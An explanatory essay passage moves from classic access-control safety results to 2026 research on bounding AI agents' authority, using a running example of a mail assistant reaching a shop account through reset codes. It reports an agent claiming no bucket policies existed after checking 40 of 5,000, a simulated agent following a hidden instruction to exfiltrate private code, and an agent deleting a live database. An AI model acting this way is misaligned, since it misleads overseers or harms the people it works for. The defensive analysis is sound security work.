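Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave the question its standard form. They set out a system's permissions in a table called an access matrix. Subjects label the rows, objects label the columns, and the cell where the two meet lists what that subject may do to that object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run the first and read the second:

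| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. One command in the example lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't have it.

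By this definition almost every useful system is unsafe, because Sam can always share his own files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether the system is safe. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara point out that this removes too much, because other people can use a trusted subject as an intermediary even if she never initiates a change herself. They keep trusted subjects in the matrix and exclude only the changes those subjects initiate.

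The words "didn't have it" can be read in two ways. Suppose Joe starts with the right to read Data, loses it and later gets it back. The original definition counts this as a leak, because the cell lacked the right a moment earlier. A definition that compared the cell with the starting matrix would not. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman probably meant the second definition. They also corrected two errors in the original paper, but its main result holds under both definitions.

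### Why no method works for every system

The main result is that no program can answer the safety question for every system. Harrison and colleagues proved it by making a matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
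2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square. One subject also has a right that records the machine's current state and position.
3. Each step of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
4. One right stands for the machine's final state, so it enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

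A program that could always determine whether this right might appear could also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible. Writing a different program for each system doesn't solve the problem, because Harrison and colleagues also showed that there can be a single system for which no program always gives the correct answer.

Real computers have limited storage, so in principle a program could try every matrix that fits. But a matrix with 10 rows, 10 columns and 3 possible rights has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Harrison and colleagues proved that even when no command can create anything, the question is "PSPACE-complete", which probably means the time needed to answer it grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

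Harrison and colleagues found that the question is decidable, even when commands can create new objects, if each command may perform only one operation. No command can then both create an object and give somebody rights to it, so the matrix can't keep growing like the tape. But even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, and they admit that systems restricted this way are "not terribly realistic".

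### The take-grant model

The answer comes much faster if rights can spread in only a few ways. Lipton and Snyder showed this for the take-grant model in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977). Bishop describes the model in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988) as a graph in which each arrow is labelled with rights such as read, write, take and grant. A subject with the take right over a node can copy any right that node has. A subject with the grant right over a node can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up their own rights.

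Suppose an agent has the take right over a mail tool, and the tool can read an archive:

Agent —take→ Mail tool —read→ Archive

The agent can take the tool's right in one step and then read the archive directly:

Agent —read→ Archive

A second graph of three nodes is less obvious. Here a payroll program can read the payroll records and has the take right over the agent:

Agent ←take— Payroll program —read→ Payroll records

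The agent has no right over the payroll program, so the records look safe. But if the two cooperate, the right can travel against the arrow:

1. The agent creates a new folder and has both take and grant rights over it.
2. The payroll program takes the grant right over the folder from the agent.
3. The payroll program grants the folder the right to read the payroll records.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

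Between two subjects, the direction of a take or grant arrow doesn't matter. Bishop proves that a node can obtain a right exactly when some node already has it and a chain of suitable take and grant links connects the two. Although subjects could create any number of new nodes, a program only has to search the current graph for this chain, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the graph's size.

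Bishop attributes this to the rules being "mono-operational", the restriction that Harrison and colleagues studied. That can't be right under their definition, because the create rule both makes a node and adds rights to it. His proof suggests a better reason, which is that new nodes can relay a right to an existing node, but the rules can only copy kinds of rights to it that some node already has.

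Take-grant is too simple for many real systems, but safety can also be decided in some more realistic models. Li and Tripunitara studied an early scheme by Graham and Denning, in which owners decide who else may use their files and can transfer ownership. Their method decides safety in cubic time, so doubling the input multiplies the work by about eight. Sandhu showed that the efficiently decidable cases of a more general model include take-grant and several other models.

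| System | Can a program always answer? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any access matrix | No | – |
| No command creates anything | Yes | Probably exponential |
| One operation per command | Yes | Probably exponential if the commands can vary |
| Graham and Denning's scheme | Yes | Cubic |
| Take-grant | Yes | Linear |

The 1976 result shows that a designer can easily choose rules that make it impossible to decide whether a system is safe. A company that cares about the answer can choose simpler rules. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the result as saying that nobody can ever decide safety.

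### What changes when behaviour counts

These methods all calculate permissions, not authority. Bishop adds a second set of rules for information, which can pass between subjects without either gaining a right. For instance, if one subject can write to a file and another can read it, Bishop assumes that information does flow between them.

Miller and Shapiro object that this kind of assumption leaves out programs written to enforce security. It led researchers to "prove" that certain systems could not enforce policies that programmers had already enforced in them. One of these policies was revocation, the withdrawal of a right after it has been granted. To keep an agent's access to a file revocable, a company could give the agent access to a small forwarding program instead of to the file. The forwarder passes on the agent's requests until the company switches it off. An analysis that ignores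 the forwarder's code finds a permanent route from the agent to the file.

Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, distinguishes between the permissions a program has now, those it will eventually gain, and the limits an analyst can calculate. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model programming language to propose formal definitions of permission and authority, and distinguishes current, eventual, behavioural and topological bounds.

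Suppose an agent can send requests to a reporting program, which has access to sales, stock and payroll files and could give the agent access to any of them. The program's code only ever gives out the sales and stock files, and the agent will in fact only ask for sales. The four bounds on the agent's permissions are then:

| Bound | What it depends on | Files the agent can open |
|---|---|---|
| Current (C) | Permissions now | None |
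| Eventual (E) | Permissions and what every program will actually do | Sales |
| Behavioural (B) | Permissions and the code that somebody has checked | Sales, stock |
| Topological (T) | Permissions alone | Sales, stock, payroll |

If the analyst has read the code correctly, each set fits inside the next:

C ⊆ E ⊆ B ⊆ T

Nobody can calculate E in general, because it depends on everything that will happen. B is the most useful of the four, but calculating it requires establishing what the reporting program will never do. That is feasible for a short piece of code, but if a language model decides which files to give out, an analyst has little basis for excluding payroll and may have to fall back on T.

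Authority has corresponding bounds, which would also include learning the salaries if the reporting program quoted them in its answers.

### Logins that lead from one computer to the next

Practical tools usually solve an easier problem. They take a snapshot of an organisation's permissions or logins and calculate what somebody could reach through them.

When an employee logs in, her computer normally stores a credential so that it can act for her without asking for the password again. An intruder who controls the computer can use the credential too. If she is an administrator on other machines, the intruder can take over those machines and use the credentials of whoever is logged in there. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack.

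The input was eight and a half days of login records from one large organisation in March 2007, together with its lists of group members and administrators. The graph had 351,919 machines, accounts and groups, and about 4.5 million arrows. Unlike in a personal account graph, each arrow is enough on its own to reach the next node, so an ordinary path search works.

Of 1,000 machines picked at random from those with logins, 981 could each lead to the takeover of more than 1,000 others, assuming that people keep logging in to the same machines. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that stored credentials vanish at once and no login ever recurs. In a sample of 100 machines, the median starting point still led to more than 700 others within a day.

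Heat-ray then looks for links to remove. It estimates the benefit b of removing a link e by counting shortest paths, the most direct routes through the graph from one node to another:

b(e) = number of shortest paths that cross e

People need some links for their work, so the program also estimates how disruptive it would be to remove each one. It learns this from the proposals that an administrator accepts or rejects. Over ten rounds it made 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable. The review took less than three hours. In the revised graph, only 41 of 1,000 machines could still lead to more than 1,000 others, 96% fewer than before.

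Many of the early gains came from machines on which groups with thousands of members had administrative rights. Simpler rules of thumb did worse. The best combination of these rules, which restricted both powerful groups and powerful accounts, left more than 240 of the 1,000 machines able to start a large attack.

Dunagan and colleagues calculated these figures from the graph rather than measuring actual break-ins. The graph leaves out software flaws that would give an intruder more routes, and firewalls that would block some. They analysed only one organisation because such data could be used to plan an attack on it.

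The analysis in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) needed only login records. It used two ten-hour workdays from a Los Alamos National Laboratory dataset of 708 million successful logins over nine months. It linked each user to every computer where that user had logged in, then measured the largest connected component, which is the biggest group of users and computers joined by some path. When this group is smaller, a thief with one credential can reach fewer computers.

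They wanted to know whether limiting the number of credentials stored on each computer would break up the group. In a random graph with n computers, m users and d stored credentials per computer, a large connected group appears when this quantity passes 1:

d(d − 1)n / m

With 1,000 active computers and 10,000 users, it is 0.6 for d = 3 and 1.2 for d = 4, so a limit of three credentials per computer should keep the network split into small groups. The real network had no such threshold, because a few accounts logged in to very many computers and kept it connected. Shrinking the largest group below a tenth of its original size required a limit of two credentials per computer, which the researchers thought impractical.

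They then added a limit on how many computers each user could be logged in to. The largest group on the first day had 26 computers with both limits at three, and 1,476 with both at five. In their conclusion, they call the method "easily implementable", but its strongest result depends on the second limit, which they had earlier said might not be practical. They also assumed that people would work the same way under the new limits.

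The login graph can overstate an intruder's reach because it includes every login as a usable step, regardless of who has enough control of a machine to steal credentials from it. It can also understate that reach because it leaves out permissions that nobody used that day and the central login servers, which the researchers removed because every user connects to them.

### Directories and cloud policies

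Most large companies keep a directory, a central record of their users, computers and groups. BloodHound, a tool made by the security company SpecterOps, turns directory data into a graph and searches it for routes to valuable accounts. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) contrasts such attack graphs with access graphs. An access graph shows an auditor which users can access which resources. Today's General Counsel's *Rethinking Identity Risk Through Attack Paths* explains that intruders often use a sequence of legitimate permissions, and that a list of each user's own access doesn't show how those permissions connect.

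The result is a set of paths that an administrator can inspect and cut. A path won't appear if it runs through a system whose data nobody has collected. BloodHound long concentrated on Microsoft's directories, so it would have missed a route that began at a code host, as the Drift theft did. Security Boulevard (2025) reports that an extension lets BloodHound import data from GitHub, Snowflake and Microsoft's SQL Server. Woods (2025) added links that the standard data did not show, between on-premises computers and their identities in Microsoft's cloud.

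Cloud services pose a different problem because no single list shows who can open what. One policy may give an employee access to all storage, while another, attached to a particular storage folder (a "bucket"), admits an outside company. Other settings may block either of them. In simplified form, with I for the requests that identity policies allow, R for those that resource policies allow and B for those that something blocks, the allowed requests A are:

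A = (I ∪ R) − B

Automated reasoning can check A without listing every request. A program translates the policies into a logical formula, then either finds an allowed request that breaks a stated rule, such as "no outsider can read this bucket", or proves that none exists. If the translation is accurate, the proof covers every possible request.

Such a check takes the present policies as fixed, so it can succeed where the general safety question has no answer. The proof may no longer hold after somebody edits a policy. The check also covers only permissions, so it would miss a support agent that passes on the bucket's contents, or an outsider with a stolen key.

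### AI agents as investigators

An administrator can now ask an AI agent to work out who has access to what. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) compared three systems on this task in a company's live Amazon cloud environment. They work for Sola Security, which makes one of the systems.

That system, the Sola Security Brain, prepares a graph of the environment in advance and queries it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were general coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. They had read-only access and Amazon's command-line tool, and had to find out what the environment contained. All three answered the same 28 questions, some of which were about blast radius, the resources that one error or compromise can affect before a new authorisation is required.

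The researchers had no complete list of correct answers. They used a language model to split the answers into separate claims, pool the claims from all three systems, weight them by importance and check them. Each system's score was roughly:

coverage = weight of the system's supported claims ÷ weight of all claims in the pool

| Questions | Number | Sola | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
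| All | 28 | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Access and reachability | 5 | 0.474 | 0.300 | 0.274 |
| Blast radius | 4 | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| "For my riskiest role, what can it reach?" | 1 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Sola's 55% score is its share of the facts in the pool. The pool leaves out any fact that all three systems missed, so Sola's true coverage could be much lower.

The product did best on questions about a whole population, such as ranking every resource by blast radius, where it scored 0.74 and the others 0.16 and 0.11. The question in the last row of the table is the closest to asking what one agent could reach, and all three scored almost the same on it. One question is little evidence, but it gives no reason to think an administrator needs the product to trace a single account.

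The researchers have a stake in the result, which calls for some caution, although they disclose most of the weaknesses themselves. The systems used different models, and the coding agents had none of the security instructions or extra tools that a company might give them. Sola's reported cost per question was about an eighteenth of Claude Code's, partly because it used a cheaper model, and the figure leaves out the cost of preparing the graph. Still, it makes sense that a system with a complete inventory would count things better than one that has to build an inventory for every question.

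The most useful finding concerns a mistake Claude Code made when asked which roles could read the company's storage buckets. It answered that no bucket policies existed, but it had sampled 40 of about 5,000 buckets. Across the company, 65 buckets had a policy that granted read access to anyone, and five outside accounts had access to some buckets. Other settings may have blocked part of this access, but somebody would have had to know about the policies to check. Claude Code disclosed its sample size in a separate field below the answer.

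Both coding agents made this kind of mistake, which Goldberg and colleagues call "sample-and-generalise". They did not measure how often it happened.

### Overestimates and underestimates

A company's graph can overestimate or underestimate reach, just as Ruth's can. Administrators have to investigate each false route, and a real one is easy to miss among hundreds of false ones. Correct results can also be too numerous to help. When 981 of 1,000 machines can start a large attack, an administrator who gets a warning about each one still doesn't know where to begin. Heat-ray was useful because it ranked the links by how many routes would disappear if they were removed.

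Underestimates are harder to notice than overestimates because people can test a false route and find that it fails, but they can't test a route that was never reported. Goldberg and colleagues point out that underestimating a blast radius moves the most important asset down the list of things to fix, and that people don't return to an exposure after reading that it doesn't exist.

The topological bound assumes the worst about every program, but it can still underestimate reach. If its input omits even one link, such as a forgotten key, the bound can wrongly indicate that something is out of reach.

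The storage example shows how weak a partial search can be. If Claude Code had picked its 40 buckets at random, the chance of missing all 65 open policies would have been about:

(1 − 65/5,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.59

The search would probably have found nothing even with 65 policies to find, so it can't support the claim that there are none. "No policies found in 40 of about 5,000 buckets" would have been accurate, and the administrator would have known to keep looking.

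## Measuring and limiting the authority of AI agents

A company that cannot list everything an agent might reach can still limit what it gives the agent. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to do this, and most offer a score or a proof that some limit holds. Such a proof covers only the links in its model. For Ruth, the link that matters is the shop's password reset rule, which neither her mail provider nor the maker of her assistant has a record of.

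### Scoring permissions that combine

A company can give each of its agents reasonable permissions and still create a dangerous combination. Suppose one agent writes a report, a second reads it and approves a release, and the first can then open whatever the second released. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations.

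The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and teams below it. The distance d between two permitted actions depends on the smallest unit that contains both resources:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of that unit, with the whole company at depth 0, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. The table uses F = 1.75, as in most of Parisel's worked example.

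| Smallest unit containing both resources | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 0 | 0.875 |
| Division | 1 | 0.219 |
| Department | 2 | 0.055 |
| Team | 3 | 0.014 |

An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can message each other. The largest distance between their relevant actions must also reach a threshold that the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy, E(U), is everything it may do plus everything that the agents it can influence may do:

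E(U) = ∪ A(V), over U itself and every agent V that the arrows lead to from U

Here A(V) is the set of actions that V may perform. A system satisfies "least autonomy" if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a fixed distance, someone has authorised every arrow, and no agents match any pattern on a list of dangerous ones, such as the one with the report and the release.

Parisel calls this a static policy analysis because it examines permissions as they stand and does not track what agents do. The paper applies it to ten invented agents.

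The threshold can hide the patterns that the method is meant to find. In the worked example, the analysis flags a requesting agent and an approving agent only because the approver may also read an unrelated engineering policy. That permission raises the largest distance between them to 0.219, which is exactly the threshold. Without it, the largest distance would be 0.055, the arrow would disappear, and the analysis would no longer report the conflict, although the requester could still mislead the approver in the same way.

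Ruth's assistant would score zero because all its permissions concern one mailbox, and the distance between two actions on the same resource is always zero. An analyst could add the shop to the tree and record that the inbox controls it, but the test for dangerous patterns would still check for a second agent that already has access to the shop. The method can therefore find reach through other agents but not through a service's recovery rule.

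### A blast radius that cannot grow

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets limits on an agent while it works. A gateway outside the model checks each action against a signed record of the session. Administrators give every resource a blast score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard damage would be to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. The maximal blast radius at step i of a delegation chain is:

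BRᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − cᵢ}

Rᵢ is the set of resources in the agent's scope, βᵢ is the agent's budget, and cᵢ is the amount the chain has already used. The agent can reach a resource only if it is in scope and its score fits within the remaining budget.

The proof that this set cannot grow is short. At each step, the gateway may remove resources from the scope but not add any. It may lower the budget but not raise it, and it carries forward the amount already used. Both parts of the formula therefore shrink or stay the same, which gives:

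BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁

The next table uses Muruaga's sample scores of 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer record and 0.88 for a production database. It assumes that all four stay in scope and that the budget falls by the suggested default of 30% at each step.

| Position in the chain | Budget | Already used | Remaining | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | All four |
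| First agent | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | Calendar entry, document |
| Sub-agent, after one calendar change | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 | Calendar entry |

The gateway also blocks forbidden combinations of actions. For example, an agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but the gateway can stop it from doing both in one session.

Muruaga tested the gateway by assuming that the attacker already controlled the model and feeding the attacker's tool calls directly into the system. The results therefore don't depend on how well a model resists manipulation.

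| Test set and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway was good at stopping attacks that need two steps, but it did much less against a single harmful action within the agent's permissions, which explains the 60.4%. It also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. An attack split between two sessions also gets through, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each session.

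Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, this protection lowered the agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused all actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them.

The scope for Ruth's assistant contains her mailbox but not the shop, so the theorem holds but doesn't cover her shop account. An administrator could give the mailbox a high blast score, or forbid reading mail and submitting a web form in the same session. The gateway might then protect the shop, but the administrator would first have to know about the reset rule. In the banking tests, the gateway blocked every attempt to change the user's password, compared with an 87.5% success rate without it. But the agent in those tests used a password tool whose calls the gateway could inspect.

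### Checking the whole chain at each request

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep delegations in a live graph, so that a service can check the whole chain each time an agent makes a request. An agent may open a resource only if it is in both of these sets:

agents with an active session in the resource's scope ∩ agents that a permitted person has delegated to, directly or through other agents

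A scope here is a context such as a project or department. Delegations can expire and have other conditions. In one of the paper's examples, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network.

Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent gets access only when a person has the same access, a valid chain links that person to the agent, and a session is active in the right scope. This makes revocation easier than with exchanged tokens. If Ruth's mail service used such a graph and she removed her assistant, the chain to the refund agent would break and that agent's next request would fail.

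The theorem does not show that permissions narrow along the chain. In the basic rules, a delegation isn't tied to one operation. If Ruth may both view and edit a document, an agent she appoints to view it would also pass the check for editing, unless someone adds a condition to the delegation. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of permissions to whoever designs the policy.

The tests measured speed, not resistance to attack. With about 786,000 relationships in the graph, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the agent rules, because a few checks were much slower.

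Ruth's shop would not check her mail service's graph. If the assistant reset her password at the shop, it would also log in as Ruth. The shop would treat that login as hers, so a theorem about what agents may do does not cover it.

### What a guarantee about narrowing leaves out

Some tokens have a similar guarantee built in. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that use cryptography to stop anyone from widening a token as agents pass it on. In some of these systems, a model selects the original scope, so a token can start out too broad even if it narrows correctly at every later step.

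Narrowing a token does reduce authority if nothing else changes. Let reach(K) be everything an agent can get to from a starting set K, calculated on an account access graph. Removing something from K never adds anything to the result, so for two sets of permissions S₁ and S₂:

if S₂ ⊆ S₁, then reach(S₂) ⊆ reach(S₁)

But an agent starts with more than its token. Suppose Ruth's assistant can read and label her mail but has no browser. It passes a read-only token to the other company's refund agent, which has a browser. E is the ability to read her email, as before, and W is a way to enter a code on a website. The shop's rule is:

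Shop ⇐ E ∧ W

| | Assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the token | Read and label mail | Read mail |
| Starting set | E | E and W |
| Can reach the shop account | No | Yes |

The permissions shrank as the work passed down the chain, but the authority grew. This could have happened even if every server checked the token correctly, because no token granted access to the browser or contained the shop's rule. Muruaga's gateway could refuse the shop as out of scope if the refund agent's browser had to go through it, but a browser on another company's machines probably would not have to.

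A test that only counts blocked attacks could miss this link if none of the attacks used it. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations also examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

### Temporary authority with a running cost

An agent's needs change from task to task, so a fixed set of permissions is usually too broad for some tasks and too narrow for others. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent a small baseline and lending it more when it needs more. In their example, a loan lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The system that issues the credentials charges each loan to a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is:

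cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one loan, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. The main forbidden combination is access to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send something out or change something. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic rate. With two, it pays 3 times the basic rate, and the issuer refuses the third at any price. Past loans still count after they end, because private text may remain in the agent's context.

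Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coding agent that has to fix a failed build. It reads the code first and borrows write access only for the last six minutes, which uses 93 units in total. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second case, the agent follows a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It gets access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out, but the issuer refuses both of its requests for a way to publish them.

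The budget puts a firm limit on extra authority, measured as power multiplied by time. In the example, a full budget is 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Without extra credit from the owner, the limit for one hour is:

600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units

That is enough to read at most fifteen repositories for the whole hour, and fewer once the multipliers apply. The limit applies to exposure, not harm, because an agent can leak a file in seconds.

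These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to show the mechanism. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would choose cheaper plans if shown the costs. Their guarantees also assume that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. They call this their most demanding assumption, and the shop's reset rule violates it.

Forbidding the combination could still protect Ruth even if nobody knew about that rule. Her inbox contains both strangers' text and private data, so the issuer would not let her assistant use a browser that can submit forms or send mail in the same session. Ruth would have to send the drafts herself.

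### When a permitted action returns something new

An agent can also gain authority by acquiring a resource. Suppose Ruth lets her assistant rent a small server for $20. The order is valid and the price is right, but the server comes with an identity that can read all her stored files. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that every check on such a purchase can succeed without anyone deciding whether the agent should be able to use what it bought.

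One approach puts a broker between the provider and the agent. The broker quarantines each new resource and checks with the provider what it can do before deciding whether to activate it. The agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, never the credential itself, and the broker checks again each time the reference is used.

Let H be everything already active under the same owner and policy, and x the new resource. The broker activates x only if its powers stay within the limit for that kind of purchase and the combined set is safe:

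Safe(H ∪ {x})

The rule can forbid combinations of resources, such as one that reads sensitive data and another that publishes. It also counts resources across separate grants, so an agent cannot avoid a limit of one worker by enrolling four free workers under different names. A refund does not reduce the count, because the credential may still work after the money is returned.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties from eleven assumptions. One assumption is that every relevant acquisition and use passes through the broker. Another is that the broker can determine every policy-relevant property of a resource or, if it can't, uses worst-case values or rejects the resource.

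The researchers' reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases, the broker controlled Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start request. These tests show that the software follows its rules on cases the researchers prepared. It is less certain whether real providers supply enough information. In an audit of 32 units from five sources, no unit alone supplied everything an activation decision needs.

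A reset code is also a new credential, but it reaches Ruth's assistant as text in an ordinary email. The broker quarantines only credentials acquired in registered ways, and reading a message would not normally be one of them. To catch the code, someone would have to treat messages as possible credentials and hold back those that might give access to an account.

### Keeping recovery messages away from the agent

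Ruth cannot put a gateway in front of the shop, but she has several ways to change what her assistant receives. Reasoning and expert advice support each of them more than tests with agents do.

Ruth could give the assistant its own account. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that every agent should have a dedicated identity, and Ibrahim and Li's design requires one. A separate identity helps Ruth see what the assistant did and turn it off. But if the assistant still has full access to her inbox, it can read the same reset codes as before. To reduce its authority, Ruth would have to give it a separate mailbox that no service uses for recovery and forward only the messages it needs, since forwarding everything would include the reset codes.

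She could instead leave the assistant in her main inbox and move recovery for her important accounts to an address that it cannot read. With P for the shop password and E₂ for the ability to read the second inbox, the rule changes from P ⇐ E to:

P ⇐ E₂

This should matter at most sites, since Li and colleagues found that most accept email alone. But it fails if the first inbox can recover the second, as in the loops that Kraus and colleagues mapped, because that adds the rule E₂ ⇐ E. A shop that keeps only one address per customer would also send its receipts and delivery notices to the second inbox, where the assistant could not use them. And if Ruth stops checking that inbox, she may not have access to it when she needs it.

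A filter could withhold only the recovery messages from the assistant. Gmail's scopes do not offer this, so a separate program would have to read all her mail and pass on the rest. If the filter looks for recovery messages, it may miss one with unfamiliar wording, and one may be enough to take over an account. Passing on only mail from approved senders would be safer, but the assistant would then miss messages from new people.

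*Agentic Email* describes a stricter arrangement that somebody told Fowler about. The agent can read mail but has no internet connection. It writes its drafts to a file for a person to review, and the file is plain text so that nobody can hide instructions in the formatting. In the earlier notation, the agent has E but not W. Fowler accepts that this agent is far less capable than one with full use of the mailbox, and he doesn't claim that the arrangement removes all the risk. A reviewer could still miss a code in a draft and send it out.

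### Time limits and human approval

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it, but it does little to stop a fast mistake. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recounts a practitioner's report that an agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The same credentials gave access to the backups, which could not be recovered. A token that expired after an hour would not have prevented the deletion.

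Jarmak recommends that no credential available to an agent be able to delete or change backups. The incident is self-reported, but any company can check whether one of its own credentials has access to both. Ruth's recovery address serves a similar purpose to a backup, since she needs it after something has gone wrong, which is another reason to keep it out of the assistant's reach.

Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as changing a password, adding a recovery address or registering a device. In Muruaga's design, each approval works once and only for the exact action the person saw. In tests, the gateway rejected reused and expired approvals. But the tests used a simulated person, so they don't show how often real people would notice a harmful request.

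Jarmak suggests asking for one approval per meaningful decision, such as a complete deployment plan, to avoid the reflexive approvals that South warned about. In the simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, the owner gets one request covering 22 private repositories instead of 22 requests, which makes it much easier to see that something is wrong. They also recommend writing the request from the issuer's records, because a hidden instruction could control the agent's explanation. They propose user studies of both ideas but have not run them.

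The approval request should go to Ruth's phone, not to the inbox that the assistant reads. The assistant's software also has to recognise a security change. That is easy if the assistant calls a tool named "change password", but harder if it fills in a form on the shop's website.

### The cost of too little access

Many programs could probably lose permissions and still work as well. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

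Cutting permissions too far can also cause problems. Jarmak describes a practitioner's summary of a year of using agents inside an organisation, where agents reasoned from incomplete information when permissions were too narrow, and small mistakes had large consequences when permissions were too broad. The summary is one organisation's account of its own experience and doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

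Jarmak would separate permission to read from permission to write. An agent that investigates a failed software release could read the logs, the settings and the running version, but change none of them. If it proposes going back to an earlier version, a person or a separate policy check approves that one operation, and the permission expires afterwards.

This works less well for an inbox, where reading is the dangerous permission. Jarmak notes that a read-only agent can still disclose what it reads, and Ruth's assistant might also use a reset code it finds there. She therefore has to keep some messages from the assistant, which will sometimes make it less useful. For example, if the shop's messages go to a different inbox, the assistant can't tell her that a parcel is late.

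Ruth can check whether the restriction works. Jarmak recommends testing that a limit blocks what it should and still allows the intended work. Ruth could request a reset for her own shop account, then check that the assistant cannot see the message but can still find an ordinary email. Jarmak advises repeating such tests whenever a role or tool changes. Ruth would also need to repeat hers when the shop changes its recovery rules, which it may do without telling her.
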